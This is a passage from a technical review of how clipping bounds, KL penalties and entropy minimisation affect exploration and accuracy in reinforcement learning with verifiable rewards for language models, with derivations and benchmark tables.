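| No lower clip | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No upper clip | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper clip helped the model solve more problems at least once in 32 attempts, but a single attempt was no more likely to succeed. The largest gain in pass@32 was on AIME 2024, from 26.3% to 38.2%. Results also varied more between runs when either clip was removed. On MATH-500, the standard deviation of average accuracy was 2 points with both clips and more than 10 with either one removed, probably because at least one run in each of those two settings went badly wrong.

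Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained and tested on the school-level word problems of GSM8K, made eight attempts per question. The settings with higher entropy improved pass@8 but left mean@8, the average accuracy of the eight attempts, about the same.

They found a similar split when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 15 combinations of clipping bounds. Runs with higher entropy had clearly higher pass@32 on GSM8K, but entropy had no consistent relation to average accuracy. This supports the idea that looser upper clipping preserves alternative solutions, though GSM8K is an easy benchmark.

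These results agree with the reason *DAPO* gives for not raising $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$. Removing the lower clip, which is the extreme case of raising $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$, lowered both entropy and scores. Park and colleagues also treat a smaller $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ as another way to preserve entropy. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.15 means that a token with probability 0.01 in a wrong answer stops contributing to the gradient once its probability falls to 0.0085, instead of 0.008.

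Lowering $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ leaves little room for error, however. In the 15 combinations, entropy exploded whenever $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ was 0.1, but not when it was 0.15. Leaving it at 0.2 is safer for a developer who cannot test several values.

### How far entropy can move in one round

Petrenko and colleagues, a team mostly at Apple, derived limits on how much a clipped update can change entropy. If $H_{\text{old}}$ is the entropy at a position when the model wrote its answers, the entropy after training on them satisfies

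$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}})\,H_{\text{old}}\le H_{\text{new}}\le(1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,H_{\text{old}}$$

At a position with 0.30 nats, entropy can fall to 0.24 or rise to 0.36 with the usual bounds, or to 0.384 with Clip-Higher.

The upper limit follows from two inequalities. Under the new policy, the average of $-\log\pi_{\text{new}}$ is at most the average of $-\log\pi_{\text{old}}$, because the difference is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Each token's new probability is at most $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ times its old one, so the average of $-\log\pi_{\text{old}}$ under the new policy is at most $(1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})H_{\text{old}}$. The same argument with the two policies swapped gives the lower limit.

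The inequality describes an idealised version of PPO, because it assumes that the probability of every token in the vocabulary stays within the bounds. Clipping does not guarantee this, since one large step or updates to other tokens can push a probability outside the bounds.

Even in the ideal case, the limits apply only within each round, so entropy can still collapse over many rounds. If entropy fell by 20% in each of ten rounds, the total loss would be 89%.

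Petrenko and colleagues argue that Clip-Higher still favours growth because it allows larger rises than falls. With the usual bounds, the largest fall followed by the largest rise leaves entropy at $0.8\times1.2=0.96$ of its starting value. With Clip-Higher, it ends at $0.8\times1.28=1.024$. These are only the extremes, and changes between them depend on the rewards.

### Rounding errors that move the bounds

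Small rounding errors in the importance ratio can also change which tokens are clipped. Many training systems round log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits, before computing the ratio. For a token with probability near 0.01, adjacent rounded log-probabilities are 0.031 apart, so the computed ratio can be 1.17 or 1.21 but nothing in between. A token whose true ratio is 1.19 may therefore appear to exceed the upper bound of 1.2.

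Petrenko and colleagues prove that these errors raise the computed ratio on average, assuming that the two rounding errors are independent and equally likely to go either way. The average rises because an upward error in a logarithm increases the ratio slightly more than an equal downward error reduces it. In their measurements, rounding made tokens hit the upper bound more often and the lower bound less often. According to Park and colleagues' results, both changes should lower entropy.

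The average bias seems too small to explain this pattern, though. It is only about 0.008% for a token with probability 0.01, according to the approximation in the proof, while individual errors can reach 3%. The measured asymmetry may have another cause, such as errors that are not independent.

Rounding changed the clipping outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens, but correcting it appeared to have a large effect on entropy. When Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AppWorld with the *DAPO* bounds, entropy collapsed. When they kept the log-probabilities at full precision and switched training from bfloat16 to float16, a 16-bit format with more significant digits, entropy grew rapidly. The curves average three runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

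The result came from both changes together, so the clip may not explain all of it. Float16 also makes gradients more accurate and reduces the mismatch between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them. Still, some published cases of entropy collapse may come partly from numerical errors. And if so few tokens can matter this much, a clipping rate of 0.3% is not enough to explain why Clip-Higher had little effect on Liu and colleagues' base models.

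### Adjusting the bounds during training

A fixed upper bound that prevents collapse in one run can make entropy grow out of control in another. This happened when Petrenko and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-32B with the *DAPO* bounds.

*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) shows how excess entropy can ruin a run. It trained a Qwen model on a question-answering task and discarded updates whose estimated effect on entropy was too large in either direction. Reward collapsed at about step 700 when larger increases in entropy were allowed, and discarding more of the updates that lower entropy made it collapse earlier, at about step 150. The direction of these effects was the same across three seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, advises against relying on a looser clip and recommends Clip-Cov instead.

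ADAPO, Petrenko and colleagues' adaptive version of Clip-Higher, targets the model's starting entropy, as REPO does, but adjusts the upper clipping bound instead of the advantage. It begins with the *DAPO* bounds and leaves $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ fixed. It multiplies $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ by 1.05 when entropy is below the target, up to a maximum of 0.32, and by 0.95 when entropy is above the target, down to a minimum of 0.2.

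From 0.28, ADAPO reaches the maximum after three increases and the minimum after seven decreases. At the minimum, the clip is symmetric again and should usually lower entropy. The narrow range prevents extreme settings but also limits how strongly ADAPO can respond. In Petrenko and colleagues' tests, ADAPO scored higher than the fixed *DAPO* bounds.

ADAPO still applies the same bound to every token. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, point out that a higher bound also gives more room to tokens that are already fairly likely. A token at 0.5, for example, can rise to 0.64 instead of 0.6. Their bounds therefore depend on the token's current probability $\pi$:

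$$\varepsilon(\pi)=\alpha\pi+\beta,\qquad \alpha<0$$

Solving for the highest probability a token can reach gives

$$\pi\le\frac{1+\beta}{1-\alpha\,\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\pi_{\text{old}}$$

With $\alpha=-0.2$ and $\beta=0.3$, a token that starts at probability 0.01 can rise by about 30%, while one that starts at 0.7 can rise by only 14%, to 0.80. Applied to the upper bound, this rule raises entropy because it gives rare tokens in right answers more room to rise and common ones less. A similar rule on the lower bound reduces entropy because it lets training push down rare tokens in wrong answers more than common ones.

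Chen and colleagues use the two rules to control entropy in three ways. "Increase-then-decrease" starts with the upper rule, gradually returns to the standard clip by halfway through training, and then phases in the lower rule. "Decrease-increase-decrease" starts with the standard clip, so entropy falls at first, then phases in the upper rule during the first half of training and the lower rule during the second. "Oscillatory decay" switches to the upper rule when entropy falls to 20% of its initial value, and to the lower rule when entropy rises above a ceiling that declines throughout training.

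They tested these schedules on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the unweighted mean of the six scores. Clip-Lower loosens the lower clipping bound.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.4 | 46.7 |
| Clip-Higher | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Clip-Lower | 48.2 | 45.7 |
| Clip-Cov | 53.0 | 46.0 |
| Increase-then-decrease | 56.1 | 47.4 |
| Decrease-increase-decrease | 53.9 | 47.9 |
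| Oscillatory decay | 55.1 | 48.4 |

Clip-Higher improved on GRPO for both models, and Clip-Lower did worse, as *DAPO* would predict. The adaptive schedules had a clear advantage only on the mathematics model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best schedule beat Clip-Higher by 0.6 points and another scored slightly lower than Clip-Higher. The scores include no measure of spread between training runs, so differences this small mean little.

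All three schedules lower entropy late in training, on the view that a model should explore first and then become more consistent. Their gains are therefore not evidence for keeping entropy high throughout a run.

### Clipping whole answers or only their weights

Other methods change what the clip applies to. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced GSPO, which replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

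$$s=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, so $s$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If $s$ crosses the bound that applies to the answer, GSPO drops all of the answer's tokens from the update.

Averaging over many tokens keeps $s$ very close to 1, so the bounds have to be much tighter. Petrenko and colleagues used an $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ of 0.0003 and an $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ of 0.0004. Suppose one token in a right answer doubles in probability, from 0.01 to 0.02, and the others stay the same. In a 3,000-token answer, $s$ is 1.00023 and every token still contributes to the gradient. In a 1,000-token answer, $s$ is 1.00069, which is above the upper bound of 1.0004, so no token contributes. GSPO can therefore let a rare token rise well past 0.012 in one round, but only if the answer is long enough or the rest of it changes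 little.

This has two drawbacks. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that when an answer crosses the bound, the rule discards even tokens whose probabilities have hardly changed. An answer can also stay within the bounds when the probabilities of some of its tokens have changed a great deal, because the changes average out.

GSPO kept considerably more entropy than GRPO in Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, but their version also had a looser upper clipping limit, so the gain may not come from treating the whole answer as a unit. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) stopped using the ratio to weight the update but kept the clip. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the training reward was almost the same with and without the weight. This suggests that GSPO works mainly by excluding answers whose probability has changed too much.

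GSPO was not consistently more accurate than GRPO in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Its average accuracy was 0.8 points lower on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.8 points higher on Qwen2.5-7B.

Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO) takes the opposite approach and never drops a token. The company MiniMax introduced it in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) to keep learning from tokens whose probabilities change a lot. CISPO limits the ratio and then uses it only as a weight:

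$$J_{\text{CISPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i|o_i|}\sum_i\sum_t\mathrm{sg}(\hat r_{i,t})\,\hat A_i\log\pi_\theta(w_{i,t}\mid c_{i,t})\right]$$

Here $\hat r_{i,t}$ is the ratio after clipping, and $\mathrm{sg}$ means the training code treats it as a constant. If the upper bound is 1.28 and a token in a correct answer has a ratio of 1.5, the token's gradient is zero under PPO, but under CISPO the token still contributes with a weight of 1.28. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that limiting the weights introduces some bias but makes the updates less noisy.

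CISPO's effect on entropy is harder to predict than Clip-Higher's. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a version in which the lower bound on the weight is zero, so a token in a wrong answer that has already lost half its probability is still penalized, at half weight. PPO would have stopped penalizing it at a ratio of 0.8. Park and colleagues' results imply that continuing these penalties lowers entropy, while continuing to reward tokens above the upper bound raises it. The second effect was stronger in their paired updates, so on balance CISPO should preserve more entropy than standard clipping. *MiniMax-M1* reports that CISPO keeps entropy within a reasonable range.

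CISPO still leaves some pressure towards certainty. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) shows that, in correct answers, the ratio gives more weight to tokens that have already become more likely and less to those that have become less likely. A token with a ratio of 1.15 counts more than twice as much as one with a ratio of 0.5, so early gains tend to reinforce themselves. CISPO limits this effect by capping the weights, but below the cap it uses the same ratios as PPO.

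The best evidence for CISPO is about accuracy. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that Khatri and colleagues found it had the highest long-run performance among recent algorithms. That makes CISPO a strong choice for long training runs, but it does not show that CISPO performed well because it preserved entropy.

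## Penalising distance from the starting model

Clipping limits how far a probability can move in one round, but small moves add up over hundreds of rounds. A KL penalty limits the total change by penalising the model's distance from a reference model, usually the starting model. Several teams have dropped the penalty from RLVR, while researchers at NVIDIA kept a small one throughout some unusually long runs.

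Staying close to the starting model is different from staying random. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) separates the two effects in one identity:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$$

The first term is an entropy bonus, and the second favours text that the reference model finds likely. In the earlier example, an entropy bonus rewarded a model for spreading 1% of its probability over 150,000 nonsense tokens. If the reference gives all those tokens together a probability of one in a million, this spreading adds about 0.08 nats to the KL penalty. The penalty therefore discourages the nonsense that ruins runs with a large entropy bonus. But where the reference is confidently wrong, the penalty also discourages the model from correcting the mistake.

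### The best policy under the penalty

With a penalty coefficient $\beta$, the objective for one problem is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $y$ is a whole answer and $R(y)$ is its reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of what maximises it. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, then dividing by the total $Z$:

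$$p_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Taking logarithms gives $R(y)=\beta\,[\log p_\beta(y)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\log Z]$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_\beta)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi=p_\beta$, so $p_\beta$ is the unique optimum.

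Suppose the reference solves a problem by method A with probability 0.09 and by method B with probability 0.01, and is wrong the other 90% of the time. We treat each method as a single answer. With $\beta=0.2$, the exponential is $e^5$, or about 148, for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Multiplying each probability by its exponential gives 13.36, 1.48 and 0.90, and dividing by their sum gives 0.85, 0.09 and 0.06. Accuracy rises from 10% to 94%, but A remains nine times as likely as B. The table compares this optimum with some other policies.

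| Probabilities of A, B and wrong answers | Accuracy | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09, 0.01, 0.90 (reference) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.85, 0.09, 0.06 (optimum) | 0.94 | 1.96 | 0.551 |
| 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 1 | 2.30 | 0.539 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.41 | 0.518 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1 | 2.81 | 0.437 |

The last three policies are always right, so they would tie without the penalty. With the penalty, the 9:1 mixture scores highest. The even split between the methods is furthest from the reference, so it scores lowest of the three, below the policy that no longer uses B.

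As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the 9:1 mixture, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Dymetman calls this the filtered model.

The same coefficient affects easy and hard problems very differently. With $\beta=0.2$, the optimal accuracy is 99% on a problem the reference solves half the time, 60% on one it solves 1% of the time, and 13% on one it solves 0.1% of the time. Dymetman suggests choosing a target accuracy and calculating the coefficient from it. A target of 90% needs a coefficient of 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. These values assume raw rewards of 0 and 1. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so its coefficients are not directly comparable.

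An entropy bonus on whole answers has a similar optimum, but with a reference that gives every answer the same probability. With a coefficient of 0.2, A and B would be equally likely, but if there were 1,000 wrong answers, the model would choose one of them 77% of the time. With the KL penalty, it would choose a wrong answer 6% of the time however many there were, because the reference gives them a total probability of 0.90.

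### Does the objective aim at collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that diversity disappears because the optimum of the usual objective has little diversity. They give two reasons. When two answers earn different rewards, a small KL coefficient turns even a small difference in reward into a huge difference in probability. If both are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a coefficient of 0.001 makes the better one $e^{100}$ times as likely. When two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference model, whatever the coefficient.

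The second reason matters more in RLVR, where all correct answers usually earn a reward of 1. The mathematics is correct, but "collapse" is a strong word for the result. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so a 99:1 mixture inherited from the reference counts as a failure even though training did not cause the imbalance. In the example, the probability of B rises from 0.01 to 0.09, which raises the chance of seeing B at least once in 16 attempts from 15% to about 80%.

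With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor relative to the reference model. Pass@k on a training problem therefore cannot be lower at the optimum than at the start, for any $k$. If it falls, training has not reached the optimum, so the objective alone does not explain the drop.

GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment supports this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2 in a required format, with full reward for both numbers. Across several coefficients and random seeds, the model ended up writing only one number in all but one of the ordinary runs, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The formula predicts that the original ratio should survive, so it doesn't account for the complete loss of one number unless the starting model hardly ever wrote that number.

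One likely cause is that a model sometimes cannot remove its errors without changing which methods it uses. Suppose method A succeeds 95% of the time and method B 85%, and the model can choose between them but cannot make either more reliable. The reference again chooses A nine times as often. The best policy now multiplies that ratio by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, which makes it about 15:1 when $\beta$ is 0.2 and about 200,000:1 when $\beta$ is 0.01. If the model could instead learn to avoid the errors within each method, the ratio would never exceed about 10:1.

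Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version of the first case. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the next best's by enough, relative to the coefficient, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy. The theorem treats each strategy's reward as fixed, so it applies only to the extent that the model cannot improve the weaker strategy.

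Dymetman makes a related argument that a model can easily memorise one right answer, but needs coordinated choices at every token to keep all of them in their original proportions. His toy example has sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is right if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the last token by looking only at the middle one. It can always be right only if the middle token determines both ends, so it can keep at most three of the nine right sequences. A small coefficient pushes the policy towards this solution because even a slight gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for lost variety. In the table above, keeping B is worth $0.105\beta$, or about 0.0001 with a coefficient of 0.001. Avoiding one extra mistake in 10,000 answers would nearly offset that. Large language models are far more flexible than the toy policy, and Dymetman presents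 the argument as a qualitative prediction for them.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that the optimum becomes even. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the right answer $z$ that the reference finds most likely and gives every other right answer a bonus:

$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

In the example, B's reward becomes $1+0.2\ln 9$, or 1.44, and the optimum is 0.48, 0.48 and 0.03. In the test with two numbers, many MARA runs learned to write both about equally often. MARA also improved a model's creative answers and raised the number of promising molecules that a chemical model found. Mathematical solutions are harder because the same method can be worded in many ways. The bonus goes to any right answer to which the reference model assigns low probability, so it may reward odd phrasing as much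 as a rare method.

### Forward and reverse penalties

The penalty discussed so far is the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the trained model's answers. Swapping the two distributions gives the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's answers. A standard intuition, also given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that reverse KL lets a model settle on one likely kind of answer, while forward KL makes it cover all the likely kinds. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) applies this intuition to RLVR, attributing the drop in pass@k to reverse KL and proposing other divergences.

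GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one, such as a single bell curve to data with two peaks. A flexible model can match the target exactly, and then both divergences are zero. What the choice of penalty changes is the target itself. With a forward penalty the optimum is

$$p_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

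where $\Lambda$ is the number above the maximum reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $\beta=0.2$ in the example, $\Lambda$ is 1.024 and the probabilities are 0.74, 0.08 and 0.18. The ratio between A and B is still 9:1, and more of the answers are wrong.

The two penalties differ away from the optimum. In the example, dropping B adds only 0.105 nats to the reverse divergence but makes the forward divergence infinite. Forward KL still protects B less than this suggests, because reducing B's probability to one in a million adds only 0.09 nats.

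GRPO commonly estimates the reverse KL divergence from each sampled token as $u-\log u-1$, where $u$ is the token's reference probability divided by its current one. This estimate is correct on average, but if the training code differentiates it directly on fresh samples, the average gradient at each position is that of the forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that GRPO may have used forward KL by accident in this way, and Kezhao Liu and colleagues criticise choosing a training loss for its accuracy as an estimate. It is therefore doubtful that reverse KL caused the loss of diversity in GRPO models trained with this version of the penalty.

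*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using its own variant of GRPO, and found that reverse KL worked better. Its explanation is that forward KL probably kept entropy higher than was useful for mathematics.

### Experiments with and without the penalty

The clearest evidence against penalising distance from the reference model comes from Cui and colleagues, who tried several coefficients. The penalty kept entropy stable, but accuracy was lower than without it. This result led them to KL-Cov, which measures distance from the sampling model instead.

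*DAPO* drops the penalty for a different reason. Developers who train a model on human preferences want to adjust its behaviour without moving it far from the original. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to change a great deal, so *DAPO* considers the penalty unnecessary. The paper does not test its removal separately.

The penalty can hold such a model back. In the example, going from 10% to 100% accuracy requires only 2.3 nats of divergence, but real training also changes the style and length of answers, often in ways that aren't needed to earn the reward. If a 5,000-token answer differs from the reference by an average of 0.02 nats per token, the total is 100 nats. A coefficient of 0.04 then makes the penalty 4, more than the entire reward for a right answer, while a coefficient of 0.0001 makes it 0.01.

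More recent tests found smaller effects. Huang and colleagues trained two models with and without a KL penalty and measured average accuracy over four attempts on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B, with KL | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | Qwen3-4B, with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
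| MATH-500 | 69.6 | 71.8 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | 33.4 | 31.6 | 38.9 | 42.3 |

The penalty raised the four-benchmark average by 0.1 points on the first model and 1.0 on the second. It did not prevent a sudden loss of accuracy late in training, which also affected the other standard recipes. These numbers may be unreliable. All four pairs of AIME scores match exactly, which is unlikely for separately trained models, and another method in the same comparison has a score of 6.4% on AIME 2025, which is impossible with four attempts at 30 problems.

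*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested penalty coefficients of 0 and 0.005 with rewards based on the model's own confidence instead of a checker. For two of these rewards on a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the penalty preserved more entropy without improving final accuracy much, which matches the pattern in RLVR. This is a harsher test than RLVR because rewarding confidence directly lowers entropy.

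### Resetting the reference

Most of the evidence for the penalty comes from long runs. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction-following tasks. They used a coefficient of only 0.0001, together with Clip-Higher at an upper $\varepsilon$ of 0.4 and *DAPO*'s filter, which removes groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong. They argue that dropping the penalty makes sense for base models, but that drifting could do more harm to their model because it could already write coherent chains of reasoning. This cannot be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model and trained successfully with a coefficient of 0.001.

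As the model moved away from its reference, the penalty took up more of the loss and the updates shrank. The team's solution was to reset the reference from time to time:

1. Watch the validation scores and the KL divergence. Stop when scores fall or level off, or when the divergence jumps.
2. Replace the reference with a recent copy of the model, so that the divergence starts again from zero.
3. Clear the optimiser's stored averages of past gradients, which affect the size and direction of each update.
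4. Continue training, with new settings or data if needed.

Each reset of the reference weakens the pull toward the original model. If training reached the optimum at $\beta=0.2$, reset the reference and reached the new optimum, the formula for the optimum would give $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2R/0.2}$ after rescaling, the same as a single run with $\beta=0.1$. In this ideal case, A and B keep their 9:1 ratio. But if B has nearly vanished by the time of the reset, the new reference also gives it very little probability, and the penalty then works against its return.

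Training consisted of eight runs, and most transitions between them changed several things at once. The third run added instruction-following tasks and ended when the model began repeating answers without stopping. The fourth and fifth penalised answers that failed to end properly. The sixth and seventh doubled the number of answers per problem to 32 and included two resets. The eighth doubled the maximum answer length to about 16,000 tokens.

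The step from the first run to the second is the best test of resetting, because the settings stayed the same. When the team extended the first run without a reset, scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. After a reset, validation scores kept improving. This is evidence that resetting helps, but it does not show whether the new reference model or the cleared optimiser was responsible. A run that cleared only the optimiser would have separated the two effects.

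The team also compared four setups: plain GRPO, GRPO with the small KL penalty, GRPO with Clip-Higher, and GRPO with an adaptive entropy bonus that switched on when entropy fell below a target. Entropy fell sharply under plain GRPO and more slowly under the other three. The adaptive bonus was the most flexible but needed a carefully chosen target, so the team combined Clip-Higher with the KL penalty.

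The finished model gained 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the logic gain came from learning the required answer format, which the starting model often failed to use. These gains result from the whole training recipe, and the experiments do not isolate the penalty's effect on accuracy. They do show that long training can be productive with a small penalty, and that the penalty can slow the loss of entropy. Whether such training also widens coverage is disputed.

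### Selective penalties

An ordinary KL penalty applies the same coefficient at every token, although a model may need to change at only a few. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied a small language model that learned to add numbers step by step. Its pretraining covered numbers of up to three digits. On longer numbers, it tended to go wrong at a few "critical tokens", where it treated the number as if it were shorter. A standard penalty discourages change at these tokens, because the reference model favours the mistake. Vassoyan and colleagues modified the penalty to allow more exploration there, which made training more efficient.

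One small model and one arithmetic task are a narrow basis for general advice, but Qwen Pilot's *Sparse but Critical* (2026) gives some reason to think the pattern extends to larger models. After RLVR, a model's next-token probabilities were almost the same as the base model's at most positions and differed clearly at only a few. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the gains from training, and inserting a few base-model tokens into the trained model's answers removed them. If so few changes account for the improvement, a uniform penalty falls mostly on the changes that matter, and relaxing it at other positions would achieve little.

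*SAGE*, a 2026 conference paper, keeps the penalty but changes the reference distribution. It uses signals such as the model's uncertainty to reshape the reference during training, so that the penalty does less to reinforce the model's habitual strategies. A penalty is still useful because a model trained without one may learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

Huang and colleagues penalise only uneven growth among methods. Their regulariser measures how much the log-probability of right answers by each method has risen since the start of training, converts these increases into shares with a softmax, and penalises the distance of the shares from an even split. In the earlier example, A and B both become 9.4 times as likely at the optimum, so the penalty is zero, no matter how far the model has moved. If A became ten times as likely and B a tenth as likely, the shares would be 0.99 and 0.01,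 and the penalty would be 1.62 nats before multiplying by the coefficient.

A larger model first writes four short suggestions for solving each problem, so that training includes several methods. The full method raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2026 from 43.3% to 56.7%, a gain of four problems. It also beat GRPO with a KL penalty in all eight comparisons across the two models. Adding only the suggestions to GRPO left Qwen3-4B at 43.3% on AIME 2026, so the balancing term seems to account for most of that model's gain. The doubts about the accuracy of the published scores apply here too, and repeated runs would make the result more convincing.

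## The view that falling entropy is mostly learning

Researchers use entropy bonuses, looser clipping and KL penalties to keep entropy from falling, on the assumption that the fall is harmful. Researchers who think most of the fall is learning can cite models that improved when training rewarded only confidence, and runs that failed as entropy rose.

### Why the best policy can be certain

A model that always gives the same right answer has a pass@1 of 100%, so being able to produce a second right answer would not raise it. Any probability the model assigns to wrong answers lowers pass@1 by that amount.

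Entropy falls as a model approaches this optimum. Suppose that at a decisive step, the model chooses between one right token and one wrong token. As the right token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the entropy of the choice falls from 0.69 to 0.20 nats. Holding it at 0.30 nats would keep the model choosing the wrong token 9% of the time. Methods that hold average entropy at a target don't necessarily cause such mistakes, because the remaining entropy could come from harmless choices of wording. But the target doesn't steer entropy towards wording and away from mistakes.

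On this view, the curve that Cui and colleagues fitted to entropy and accuracy shows entropy falling as a by-product of learning. The view would also fit the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues, in which accuracy rose while entropy ended lower.

The argument is sound for the end of training but gives little reason to think that earlier falls in entropy are mostly learning. A policy that is certain of the right answers is optimal, but a model that becomes certain after 50 steps may have settled on wrong ones. The view therefore depends on how often a model's most likely answer is right before training makes the model certain of it.

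### Rewarding confidence without checking answers

A direct test is to lower entropy on purpose without giving the model any information about which answers are right. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried three ways to do this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. EM-FT samples one answer to each problem and trains the model to reduce the entropy at every position. The other two methods use reinforcement learning. EM-RL-sequence rewards an answer with its own log-probability, and EM-RL-token rewards it with the negative sum of its token entropies.

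The log-probability reward is simple to analyse if we treat each answer as a single action. Its advantage is $\log\pi(y)+H$, so a natural-gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto\pi(y)^{1+\eta}$$

This has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a lower temperature. Suppose the model gives three different final answers to a problem with probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and each step has size 1:

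| Steps | Most common answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.001 |

Accuracy on this problem nearly doubles without any checking if the most common answer is right, but falls from 35% to 12% if the second most common answer is right. The ranking of the answers never changes, so in this simple model accuracy can rise only to the share of problems on which the most common answer was initially right. This limit may not hold exactly for a real network, because it shares parameters between problems and the reward applies to whole texts instead of final answers.

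Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics problems and Eurus-2-7B-SFT on 25,000 programming problems. They compared their methods with GRPO and RLOO, which used the same problems but with a checker. SC-RL, another method that needs no checker, rewards an answer for agreeing with the others in its group. The averages cover five mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

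| Method | Checks answers | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Mathematics average | Programming average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 43.8 | 15.6 | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| GRPO | Yes | 71.8 | 21.1 | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | Yes | 73.0 | 23.3 | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| SC-RL | No | 73.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | – |
| EM-FT | No | 67.2 | 14.4 | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL-sequence | No | 67.2 | 21.1 | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL-token | No | 70.8 | 18.9 | 42.9 | 27.0 |

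EM-RL-token did slightly better than GRPO on both averages and came within a point of RLOO. EM-FT achieved most of the gain in mathematics with less than a tenth of the computation. These results are the best evidence for the view, because lowering entropy alone produced nearly all the improvement that RLVR did in the same setup.

However, the setup was not ideal for RLVR. Each group had only four answers, so a problem that the model solves 10% of the time would give GRPO no signal in about 66% of groups. A confidence reward gives a signal whenever some answers are more probable than others. The reinforcement learning runs also used early stopping on a validation set, so the methods that learned without labels may still have used checked answers to decide when to stop.

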